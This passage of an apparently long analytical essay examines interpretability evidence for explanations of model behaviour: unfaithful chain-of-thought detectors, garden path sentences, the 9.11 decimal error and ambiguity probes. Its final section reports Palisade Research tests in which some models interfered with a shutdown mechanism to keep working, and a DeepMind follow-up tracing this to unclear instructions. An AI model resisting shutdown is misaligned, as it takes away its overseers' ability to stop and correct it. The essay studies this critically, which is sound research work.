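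In one case Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct an error. Given 7×((5+9)+7), the model worked out 5+9=14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active, and when the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. This supports the everyday explanation that the model "jumped ahead to the multiplication", though only for one example. It also shows that a wrong step can be reported faithfully, since the model openly wrote down the premature multiplication. In the backwards cosine case, the number was acceptable but the account of how it was reached was false.

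Other work also focuses on correctness. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, built graphs from attention weights, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. Adding a measure of the graph's local shape improved the average performance of four existing error detectors on ProcessBench, a test set of mathematical solutions. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies a graph classifier to models that answer from documents they have looked up. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected attribution graphs, and "unfaithful" ones had fragmented graphs. The paper uses "unfaithful" to describe the model's predictions, not its explanations of itself.

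*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the cosine problem. Its detector makes two graphs of a chain of thought, each with one node per sentence. It builds the first by tracing attribution graphs from a few important tokens in every sentence and compressing them, and the second by averaging the model's activations over the words of each sentence. It then measures how badly the two graphs match, on the assumption that a faithful chain of thought should resemble the underlying computation. The researchers tested it on four sets of questions from FaithCoT-Bench, in which people have marked individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful.

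| Detector | Target | Dataset | Score | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | wrong steps | Boolean expressions | AUROC 75.9 | 58.8 |
| | | Arithmetic | AUROC 92.5 | 76.5 |
| | | GSM8K | AUROC 70.2 | 62.6 |
| Shen and colleagues | unfaithful chains of thought | LogicQA (logic) | accuracy 69.0 | 57.5 |
| | | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | accuracy 78.0 | 68.0 |
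| | | AQuA (algebra) | accuracy 77.0 | 73.7 |
| | | HLE-Bio (biology) | accuracy 78.0 | 70.2 |

The last two rows are a little uncertain because another set of results in the same paper swaps the scores for AQuA and HLE-Bio. The gains also look smaller on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On LogicQA the detector scored 60.8, while a language model that read the chain of thought and judged it scored 59.4. Zhao and colleagues' method, retrained for this task, ran out of memory on two of the four sets. Transfer between subjects was good in some cases but poor for most pairs involving algebra.

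The labels are a more basic problem. The people who labelled the chains of thought applied written criteria to what they could observe, such as whether the reasoning seemed to justify an answer already chosen, without knowing what had happened inside the model. A detector trained on their labels learns to predict what a reader would find suspicious, with the features as additional clues. If a chain of thought reads naturally and its numbers are right, as with a cosine of 0.8, a reader may well label it faithful, and a detector that caught the division by 5 would then be marked wrong.

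## Sentences with two readings, compared with versions that allow only one

One kind of explanation is that the model first interpreted a sentence one way and later corrected itself. Psycholinguists have long tested this idea on human readers with garden path sentences, which seem to have one structure at first but turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill was...", most readers first take the bill to be what the politician signed. They slow down at "was", which shows that "the bill" starts a new clause.

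Hanna and Mueller looked for the same process in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They released their study in December 2024 and published a version with the same results at a computational linguistics conference in 2025.

### One sentence in three versions

The dataset has 72 ambiguous sentence openings, 24 for each of three structures. Each opening also has two versions that change one verb so that only one reading is possible. "Rejected" needs an object, so in "After the politician rejected the bill" the bill has to be that object. "Arrived" can't take an object, so in "After the politician arrived the bill" the bill has to start a new clause.

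| Linguists' label | Ambiguous opening | Verb forcing the garden path reading | Verb forcing the other reading | Next token that fits each reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician *signed* the bill | rejected | arrived | comma / "was" |
| NP/S | The guitarist *knew* the song | wrote | said | full stop / "was" |
| MV/RR | The woman *brought* the mail | moved | shown | full stop / "was" |

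The last column is the behavioural measure. If the model continues "After the politician signed the bill" with a comma, it is treating the bill as the object, whereas "was" means it is treating the bill as a new subject. The researchers recorded the probability of the comma minus the probability of "was". The forced versions test whether this measure follows the reading, because a model might tend to put a comma after any opening clause. If the measure does follow the reading, "rejected" should raise it and "arrived" should lower it. In Pythia-70M, the forced versions had the expected effects in all three structures.

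The same design suits any explanation based on how the model interpreted an ambiguous input. A researcher needs the ambiguous input, a close variant for each reading that allows only that reading, and an output that differs between the readings. It is worth looking for the features that change the output only once these are in place. Changing the verb also changes the meaning, since rejecting a bill is different from signing it. A difference on one sentence is therefore weak evidence, and the comparison has to hold across many sentences.

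The check also exposed problems here. After "arrived", the preference for the comma fell only to about zero, although that opening rules out the comma's reading. Hanna and Mueller suggest that the sentence is unnatural, because a writer would normally put a comma after "arrived", and that "was" is only one of many possible next words. In the third structure, the version with "shown" made neither token likely, so they dropped that structure, leaving 48 sentences for the analysis of features.

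The "knew" sentences gave a different result again. Pythia-70M already preferred "was" after the ambiguous opening, so it had no misreading to correct. Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, found a similar contrast when they compared 100 garden path sentences with matched controls. They measured the surprisal (negative log probability) of the deciding word. In GPT-2, it was 5.86 higher than in the control for sentences of the "signed" type, and the increase was much smaller for the other two types. The outputs are therefore enough to show that "it misread the sentence and recovered" is a plausible explanation for one structure and a poor one for another.

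### The features behind the preference

Baitalik and Datta also measured the distance between the model's internal states on the two sentences of each pair. This distance doesn't show in what respect the states differ, so it can't distinguish a second reading from plain surprise. Hanna and Mueller instead scored each SAE feature by its effect on the difference between the two probabilities, estimated with the gradient approximation, and kept those above a threshold. This left 65 features for the "signed" sentences in Pythia-70M and 155 for the "knew" sentences. They labelled all of these by hand because they had found that language models label grammatical features badly.

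Most of the features respond to a single word and belong to the embeddings or the first two layers. One is active only on "the", which occurs in both readings and ought to favour neither, yet the feature affects the preference. In higher layers, many features are grammatical. Feature 4/14907 is active on words that could end a subordinate clause, which are "bill" in one reading and "signed" in the other. Feature 3/835 is active on the subjects of embedded clauses, such as "the song" in "knew the song was too long". Feature 4/8505 is active on object nouns, but also on nouns after prepositions, so it is only roughly an object feature. The researchers left out features that had no clear interpretation.

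The circuits are far from complete. Circuit faithfulness was 0.20 for the "knew" sentences, so the chosen features reproduced a fifth of the effect that all the model's features have on the preference. For the "signed" sentences it was 3.48, or about three and a half times the full effect. Hanna and Mueller think the "signed" circuit lacks many features that favour the garden path reading and offset the others in the full model. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved towards 1, but getting close took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand.

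*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, distinguishes two uses of circuit faithfulness. Researchers looking for the parts of a model that help with a task want a high score, and by that standard the "signed" circuit's 3.48 is better than the "knew" circuit's 0.20. Researchers who want to know how the model arrives at its behaviour also need the parts that work against that behaviour, so they want a score close to 1. The benchmark's own measures combine circuits of many sizes, but the distinction applies to a single circuit too. Explaining how the model interpreted a sentence requires the second standard. Neither circuit meets it well, since the "signed" circuit misses by 2.48 and the "knew" circuit by 0.80. These features can show that grammar influences the preference, but not that grammar decides it.

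### Reversing the preference

To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller set features to chosen values while the model ran. In the "signed" sentences, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at the final noun. They set the clause-end features to 2.0 at the verb and 0 at the noun. This is roughly the pattern expected if the clause ended at "signed" and "the bill" began a new one. The changes reversed the model's preference, making "was" more likely than the comma. The opposite changes in the "knew" sentences made the full stop more likely than "was". Setting equal numbers of random features had no effect.

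Unlike the search for features, these edits don't require every sentence to have the same length, so the researchers could repeat them on about 15,900 sentences. The results were the same, which makes it unlikely that the features fit only the original 48 sentences.

The evidence is still weaker than it looks. On the ambiguous openings, the features for each reading had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, so the edit's value of 2.0 was about five to seven times the average. Features that were off lower these averages, but the edit probably still pushed many features beyond their natural range. The random control is also rather easy to pass, because most SAE features are already at zero and only switching random features on gives a real comparison.

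In Gemma 2 2B, the edit to the "knew" sentences raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. This technically reversed the model's preference, but the edited model would produce something else more than 99 per cent of the time. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other continuations have probably become more likely than either. The edit may have changed the model's reading of the sentences, or it may have damaged the model so that it happens to rank two unlikely tokens the other way round.

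The three versions allow a better test. A researcher could copy the subject and object features from "After the politician arrived the bill" into "After the politician signed the bill", at the same positions, and measure how much of the difference in behaviour this reproduces. The openings have the same number of tokens, so the positions line up, and every copied value is one the model produces on a real sentence.

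### Whether both readings are active

Hanna and Mueller checked whether the model represented only one reading of the ambiguous openings by recording the grammatical features in layers 3 to 5. Features for both readings were active on average, as were more than half of the features for each reading. These results count against the explanation "It took the sentence one way", which suggests that the model represented only one reading.

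Some of the sentences must activate features for both readings, because both percentages are above 50. If every sentence activated only the features for one reading or the other, the two percentages could add up to no more than 100.

Hanna and Mueller compare the model's outputs on the ambiguous openings and the forced versions, but they report the feature activations only for the ambiguous openings. If the object features were just as active after "arrived", where an object is impossible, their activity after "signed" would be weak evidence of which readings the model represents.

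In a second test, the researchers trained probes, small networks that take the residual stream vectors of two words and predict the grammatical relation between them. On the ambiguous openings, the probes gave moderate probability to both readings, with more on the one that the model's outputs favoured. On the forced versions, they mostly predicted the right reading, though they did poorly with "arrived". In most cases, they still gave some probability to the reading that the verb had ruled out, so some of the probability they give to a second reading doesn't depend on the sentence being ambiguous. Either the probes are imprecise or the model still weakly represents the ruled-out reading.

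The probes and the circuits also rely on some of the same features. In layers 3 and 4, 35 to 45 per cent of a circuit's features were among the most important for the probe. This overlap gives more confidence in the features, but it also means the two tests are not fully independent. The evidence suggests that Pythia-70M favours one reading while features for the other are active, but it is unclear how strongly the model represents that other reading.

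### Different features for the follow-up question

According to the second half of the explanation, the model corrects itself. People often correct themselves only partly or not at all. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, many answer yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Hanna and Mueller wrote two such questions for each sentence, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. Pythia-70M scored exactly 50 per cent, while Gemma 2 2B scored 83.3 per cent on the "knew" type and 70.9 per cent on the "signed" type.

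The researchers found neither repair nor reanalysis, the two ways Gemma might have corrected its first reading. In repair, the later computation selects among the subject and object features from the first reading. In reanalysis, it sets those features aside and builds new grammatical features from the words. The researchers identified the features with the most effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No" and compared them with the features behind the continuations. Features shared by the two groups made up 0 per cent of the combined set for the "knew" sentences and 0.2 per cent for the "signed" sentences. The most influential features for the answers had nothing to do with grammar. Many promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of the "Yes" features were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

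Part of this gap may come from how the researchers scored the features. A feature showing that the boy is the one who smiled should favour "Yes" for "Did the boy smile?" and "No" for "Did the boy feed the chicken?" If the scores average over both questions, these opposite effects cancel, while a feature that always promotes "Yes" keeps its full score. The continuation circuits in Gemma were also very incomplete, with faithfulness of 0.07 and 0.23, so relevant features may have fallen below the threshold.

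The edits avoid the first problem. When the researchers raised the subject features and switched off the object features, Gemma's accuracy on the questions changed little. In a separate experiment, they removed the ten features from the "signed" circuit that most favoured the garden path reading, and accuracy on those questions rose from 70.9 to 72.9 per cent, which is one more correct answer out of 48. Removing the ten that most favoured the other reading changed nothing. The largest effects came from removing features for the "brought" sentences. Accuracy on the "signed" questions then fell to 60.4 per cent (five fewer correct answers) or rose to 79.2 per cent (four more), depending on which reading the removed features favoured. Both changes are in the direction one would predict if the reading did matter. They could easily be noise, but they are a reason not to treat the negative result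 as final.

Even so, the same explanation of the same sentence has much more support for one output than for the other. The features that "It took the bill as the object" refers to affect whether a comma comes next, but there is little evidence that they explain Gemma's answer to a question about the sentence. Confirming the explanation on the continuation is therefore far from enough to show that it explains the answer.

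### What remains after the correction

The word "corrects" also suggests that the new reading replaces the old one. This can't literally happen in a transformer that processes text from left to right, because the model computes the vectors for "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and nothing later in the sentence can change them. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether those vectors still matter.

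The experiment places "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" before an unrelated opening, "While the nurse washed the baby". It then measures $L$, the log-odds that the model treats "the baby" as the object of "washed" and not as the start of a new clause. Ding compares four versions of the first sentence, with "hunted" or "slept" as the verb and with or without a comma after it:

$$A = (L_{\text{hunted, no comma}} - L_{\text{slept, no comma}}) - (L_{\text{hunted, comma}} - L_{\text{slept, comma}})$$

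Punctuation is constant within each bracket, and both brackets use the same verbs. The remaining effect comes from combining a verb that can take an object with the lack of a comma to rule the object out, which is when the false reading arises.

$A$ averaged 0.72 over 22 models, which roughly doubles the odds that the model treats "the baby" as an object. The effect was about three quarters as large as the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. Ding chose this contrast after seeing results from two models, but the effect also appeared on sentences held back for confirmation.

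Ding then used activation patching to find where the effect comes from, replacing the vectors for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already a subject. On average, 37 per cent of the effect remained across nine models. In the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, about 1 per cent remained, though the margin of error reaches about 20 per cent. Replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" left the effect largely intact. So did replacing the vectors for "the deer" with ones computed under the same false reading, but after an extra sentence about a quiet morning. All these values come from real sentences, so this is stronger evidence than setting features to 2.0.

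The later vectors carry the corrected reading and make the model less surprised by the next garden path sentence. The model adds the right reading at later tokens but leaves the wrong one where it was, and each affects different parts of what follows. This would be a better description than "it corrected itself".

Ding also asked the models whether the man hunted the deer. They said yes much more often after the garden path sentence than after the version with a comma. But the sentences that produced the most wrong answers did not affect later text the most. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlation between wrong answers and effect on later text ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, although each measure was reliable by itself. This agrees with Hanna and Mueller's result for Gemma and extends it to larger models, without relying on SAEs.

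### Four patterns across the three versions

Determining which readings a model represents requires measuring the relevant features on all three versions of the sentence. Suppose an object feature has the value 1 after "rejected" and 0 after "arrived", and a subject feature has the reverse. The two features' values after "signed" then point to one of four conclusions.

| Features on the ambiguous version | Object, subject | What it would support | What else could cause it |
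|---|---|---|---|
| One reading's features at their forced level, the other's absent | 1, 0 | The model holds one reading | The SAE misses the second reading |
| Both readings' features near their forced levels | 1, 1 | The model holds both readings | The features are less specific than their labels |
| Both readings' features at reduced levels | 0.5, 0.5 | The model holds a blend | Each sentence settles one way and the average hides it |
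| A further feature, active here and absent from both forced versions | any values | The model has a separate sign of ambiguity | The feature responds to surprise or to unusual verbs |

Hanna and Mueller's figures fit either the second row or the third, and telling which requires values for the versions that allow only one reading. Whichever pattern appears, showing that the model uses the features would still require an intervention.

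The first row needs particular care because SAE features may suggest a misreading that comes from the SAE rather than the model. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs are poorly suited to structure that builds up over a sentence, because they treat each token's features as independent of the previous tokens' features. They compared 50 garden path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", with controls such as "The sailors man the boat". When they grouped words by the similarity of their SAE features, the groups matched the misleading reading, in which "old man" is a phrase. A method that first separates what the context predicts from what each word adds recovered the correct reading, in which "man" is the verb. The comparison used similarity, not interventions, so it doesn't establish which structure the model uses. More generally, Mueller and colleagues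 found that SAE features were no better than neurons at isolating a chosen variable in their benchmark.

The layer measured also affects the result. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words, some with two unrelated senses and some with one broad meaning that covers two narrower ones. When another word in the sentence pointed to one of the unrelated senses, the model's activations moved towards that sense in the middle layers, so a measurement from an earlier layer could look like a blend of the two. The broad words stayed unresolved throughout. The paper suggests that the narrower meanings may be too similar for the method to separate, or that the model may not settle on one when nothing later depends on it.

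The fourth row is different in kind from the others. Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing two readings from recognising an ambiguity. A model represents both readings if it has active features for each. To recognise the ambiguity, it would also need a mechanism that detects the conflict between them, and it would need this to understand a pun or ask which meaning the user intended. Features for an object and a subject can both be active and affect the next word without anything in the model responding to their incompatibility. Hanna and Mueller's experiments test only representation, so "The model noticed that the sentence was ambiguous" is a separate explanation that needs its own evidence.

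Some of that evidence comes from asking models directly. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), most models struggled to identify ambiguous sentences, and some tended to answer yes whatever the sentence. Yet simple linear probes on their layers could reliably tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones. The models may recognise ambiguity and fail to report it, or they may only represent both readings without recognising that the sentence is ambiguous. A probe could succeed in either case, because it can add up the activity of the features for each reading and give a high score when both are present.

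Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, went further by intervening on activations. They averaged the difference in activations between ambiguous sentences and their clearer rewrites, and used the result as a steering direction. Adding it made models more likely to say that a sentence was ambiguous, and subtracting it made them less likely to. In the lower-middle layers the effect was larger on ambiguous sentences than on their rewrites, as we would expect if the direction interacts with real ambiguity, though the researchers describe it as weak. They also chose the layer where this difference was greatest, which made them more likely to find one.

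In one of their examples, the question is when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, the model wrote that there was no ambiguity. With the direction added, it wrote that the phrase could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, although the word "current" settles which one is meant. Steering can thus make a model describe a clear question as ambiguous. Nikas and colleagues do not claim to have found the model's representation of ambiguity. This example supports their caution, because a direction that controls what a model writes about ambiguity is not necessarily one the model uses to detect ambiguity.

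## Whether ambiguity explains a wrong answer or a disobeyed instruction

People often attribute a model's mistake to an ambiguous input. This can mean three things, each with its own test. If it means that the model used the wrong reading, the model should have features for that reading, and changing them should change the answer. If it means that the model did not detect the ambiguity, nothing inside it should respond to the ambiguity itself. If it means that the ambiguity caused the behaviour, removing only the ambiguity should make the behaviour go away.

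### Reading 9.11 as a date

In July 2024, a question about which decimal is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, went viral. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all answered 9.11, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). Several readings lead to that answer. 9.11 comes after 9.9 if the numbers are read as September dates, Bible verses or software versions. A model could also treat the digits after the point as whole numbers, and 11 is more than 9. Because all these readings give the same answer, the answer alone can't show which one a model used, or whether it used any of them.

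In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are active on a text and lets users turn them up or down. One of its demonstrations used the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.11. Sandoval (2025) reports in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* that the main suspected causes were clusters of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, and that turning them down reduced the error rate by 21 per cent.

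This suggests that the neurons contributed to some of the errors, so the date-or-verse explanation became popular for good reason. But a neuron can be active on "9.11" because that string is common in Bibles and news reports, even if the model is not comparing the numbers as verses or dates. Turning down a "Bible" neuron may also remove something unrelated to the Bible that affects how the model handles numbers. A more convincing test would be to raise the same neurons to ordinary values on a pair of decimals that the model compares correctly, and check whether it starts to get them wrong.

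Sandoval found that the error in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct depended on the prompt's format. It nearly always occurred when the question was in the model's chat format or between "Q:" and "A:", and never when the plain question was followed by "Answer:". The date explanation does not easily account for this, because "Q:" would have to make a number look more like a date.

Sandoval also tried five pairs of decimals in the "Q:" format. The table compares the results with what two of the explanations predict.

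| Question | If the model reads dates | If it compares the digits after the point as whole numbers | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or 9.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 8.7 or 8.12 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3.4 or 3.25 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 7.85 or 7.9 | no such date | wrong | right |
| 10.9 or 10.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Llama made two errors on the five pairs, but comparing whole numbers predicts five, reading dates predicts four, and reading Bible verses predicts five, since the Book of Numbers does have a verse 7:85. The date explanation can't be saved by the fact that 11 September is much more famous than 12 August, because Llama should then have got the pair with 10.11 right. Five pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they show that an explanation that fits one pair of numbers can easily fail on the next.

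The internal evidence in the same study is harder to use. Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the format that worked into the format that failed, and the model then answered correctly. Copying in the other direction produced the error. This would be strong evidence that something in layer 10 carries the effect of the format, but the repair worked on only one of the two pairs that failed, although Sandoval counts four successes out of five. An appendix also lists the "Q:" wording as the format that works, which contradicts the main text. In the thousand trials behind each result, the model always picked its most likely next token, so they are close to one trial repeated a thousand times. Sandoval reports that any eight of the layer's even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, while no number of odd-numbered heads is. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so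 this would be very strange, and I would want someone else to replicate it before relying on it.

The SAE features that Sandoval lists for layer 10 are about numbers or the format of the prompt. None is about dates or the Bible. This is only weak evidence against the date explanation, because the analysis covered just the 20 most active features, and their labels are based on what activates them, without any test of what they do.

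Other explanations don't involve dates. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models often receive 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and argues that they therefore compare 11 with 9. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B reasoned in much the same way in its chain of thought, writing that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. That reasoning came before the answer, so it may well have produced it. For Llama, the token explanation is hard to reconcile with the table above, since 8.12 should split into tokens in the same way as 9.11.

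A model can answer a number comparison wrongly even when its internal states contain the information needed to get it right. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered between 50 and 70 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 50, but a linear probe on their internal states could tell which number was larger in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. Two of the models almost always named the second number, regardless of the numbers' sizes, so "it misread the number" would be a poor explanation of their mistakes.

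The comparison favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while each model saw only one. After ordinary fine-tuning on the task, the models' own answers were 84 to 96 per cent correct. Yuchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe shows what a model represents but not what it uses. Even so, the gap between the probe and the models' answers is a reason not to infer from an error that a model misread the question. Swapping the order of 9.8 and 9.11 would be an easy first check that needs no access to the model's features.

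Newer models mostly don't make the original error. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all gave the right answer by lining up the decimal places. Some slightly older models made the opposite mistake of treating version numbers as decimals. When 16x Eval asked which version is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained it with decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also treated the versions as decimals. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was likewise a poor fit for a correct answer.

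Current models still make elementary mistakes, though fewer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 per cent right on a single attempt. In an estimated 92.4 per cent of groups, it would answer all four variants correctly four times each. Across all the models, about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misjudging an image.

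Misreading remains a common explanation for the rest. Kelly and colleagues report that in 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one on the page, or accepted a false premise. A language model assigned these causes after examining each failed response with the question, the correct answer and any image. A second language model agreed on the cause in 84 per cent of cases, so the labels are fairly repeatable, but neither had evidence from inside the models being tested. The errors were also very specific. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. An explanation that names a general habit, such as "it reads decimals as dates", must also account for such patterns.

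### Neurons that separate ambiguous questions from clear ones

A model asked who was president in 1989 may name an American president without mentioning that the question leaves out the country. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model represents such ambiguity internally even when its answer doesn't show it, and that very few neurons are needed to detect it.

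The researchers used two sets of questions, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, in which each ambiguous question has a clearer rewrite. They averaged each question's residual stream vectors at layer 14 over all its tokens, and trained a linear probe on these averages to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The probe was between 90.7 and 97.1 per cent accurate in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. When the researchers instead prompted the same models to identify or clarify ambiguous questions, accuracy was between 47 and 60 per cent, close to chance.

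Zhang and colleagues added noise to the vector entries with the largest probe weights, and found that noise in one entry in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama was enough to make the probe fail. They call these entries ambiguity-encoding neurons, though each is a coordinate of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron. New probes given only these coordinates were still 88.6 to 96.9 per cent accurate. The noise test shows that the probe relies on these coordinates, but it doesn't show whether the model does.

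The clear questions are also usually longer than the ambiguous ones and contain more names, places and dates, because the rewrites add detail. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?", and other rewrites add a date or the name of a league. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison that holds length constant.

Length is a particular worry because of the averaging. If $h_{t,i}$ is coordinate $i$ at token $t$ and the prompt has $T$ tokens, the probe receives

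$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,i}$$

Suppose a coordinate has a large fixed value $C$ on the first token of every prompt and stays near zero on the other tokens. Its average over a prompt of $T$ tokens is about $C/T$, which depends only on the prompt's length. With $C = 300$, the average is 30 for a 10-token question and 20 for a 15-token question. A probe could use this average alone to separate short questions from long ones, so the coordinate would look like a neuron for ambiguity on any dataset where the clear questions are longer.

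Nobody has shown that the coordinates track question length rather than ambiguity, but several of the results fit that explanation. The same coordinates ranked highest in both datasets, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that they encode ambiguity in general. Coordinates that track length would also rank highest in both, because both datasets make questions clear by adding words. In Gemma, the single coordinate gave over 90 per cent accuracy by layer 2, which is early for detecting what a question leaves out but not for detecting its length.

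Two of the three Llama coordinates are numbers 788 and 1384. Sandoval, working on the same model, lists neurons with the same numbers at layer 25 as strongly biased towards the right or the wrong answer to the question about 9.8 and 9.11. The numbers probably refer to the same coordinates in both papers, but this isn't certain. If they do, these coordinates respond to a change of prompt format when the question stays the same.

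The probes also classed as clear 89 to 98 per cent of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of mostly clear factual questions. These questions aren't rewrites, so this is better evidence than another test on the same kind of pair. But the probes could still be detecting length unless the TriviaQA questions are as short as the ambiguous ones. A better test would vary clarity and length separately. "Who wrote Hamlet?" is short and clear, while "Who was the president in 1989, when so much was changing in politics?" is long and leaves out the country. If the coordinates follow ambiguity, they should group the second question with the short version that also omits the country.

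### A direction for ambiguity or for declining

The steering experiments test whether the coordinates affect what the model does. Zhang and colleagues took ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly, added a steering direction, and counted how often the model then declined to answer or asked for clarification. The starting rate was zero because they used only questions the model had answered directly.

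| Dataset | Coordinates changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | one or three | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| | top 100 | 38.4% | 58.2% | 28.8% |
| | all | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| SituatedQA | one or three | 23.8% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| | top 100 | 35.4% | 74.0% | 17.6% |
| | all | 73.6% | 93.2% | 56.8% |

Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The model now gave a direct answer to between 17 and 56 per cent of the ambiguous questions it had declined. An effect of about 50 per cent is large for a change to three coordinates out of 4,096. But the researchers report no control in which they change three other coordinates by the same amount, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to these three.

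The more serious difficulty is how they built the direction. They compared ambiguous questions that the model had declined with clear questions that it had answered, so the two groups differ both in ambiguity and in what the model did. Writing $\mu$ for the average activation of a group, the difference splits into two parts:

$$\mu_{\text{amb, declined}} - \mu_{\text{clear, answered}} = (\mu_{\text{amb, declined}} - \mu_{\text{amb, answered}}) + (\mu_{\text{amb, answered}} - \mu_{\text{clear, answered}})$$

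The first bracket compares declining with answering when the questions are all ambiguous. The second compares ambiguous questions with clear ones when the model answers both. Zhang and colleagues used the main axis of variation across the two groups instead of the plain difference between them, but that axis mixes the same two comparisons. They also added a suffix to each question to reinforce the style of response they wanted, which probably shifts the direction further towards declining.

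The researchers' examples support the same conclusion. Before steering, Gemma named the prime minister of Iraq. Afterwards, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. This refusal has nothing to do with ambiguity. Mistral's reply was more relevant. When asked who had won the most men's world cups, it wrote that the answer depended on the context. The researchers counted both replies as successes because their criterion included refusals for lack of information.

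The researchers could have run a cleaner test, because they had already sorted the ambiguous questions by whether the model answered. A direction built from the second bracket alone would not include any difference in whether the model declined. If adding it made the model ask which country the user meant, that would support the claim that the model has a usable signal of ambiguity. It would also help to steer the model on clear questions. A direction for declining should make the model refuse those too, while a direction for ambiguity should make it ask about alternatives, perhaps imaginary ones, as in the Dalai Lama example.

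Until someone runs such a test, it is unknown whether the model noticed the ambiguity in these questions. The probe may be detecting length or combining signs of two interpretations, and the steering may only make the model more likely to refuse.

### Unclear instructions and shutdown

Ambiguity can also be used to excuse a model's behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working, and some did so even when told to allow it. One explanation is that the models have something like a drive to survive. Another is that they had two instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and weren't told which mattered more.

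Later that year, a team at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation in a similar environment. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version of the prompt and counted how often it complied immediately.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to comply if a shutdown warning appears | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
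| The same, with the threat of wiping the model and replacing it | 100% |
| The original instructions, but shutdown comes after the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions. The first two figures make the change look larger than Palisade's results would, because the DeepMind team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless delays, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference.

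The team concluded that the unclear instructions were enough to explain the behaviour, and that this environment gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though they did not claim to have ruled one out. The last version in the table is perhaps the most informative, because a model with a drive to survive for its own sake should resist shutdown after the problems as much as before them, and Gemini showed no sign of resisting.

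The result from the clarified instruction is harder to interpret, because the new wording changed more than the ambiguity. It also told the model to keep requesting problems. The team added this after noticing that the model sometimes stopped doing anything, apparently because it took this to be the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore come from a clearer procedure. The new instruction was also stronger, and a model with a moderate preference for staying on would obey a strong enough order to allow shutdown, just as a model with no such preference would. The disappearance of the behaviour therefore shows that any preference for staying on is weaker than the instruction.

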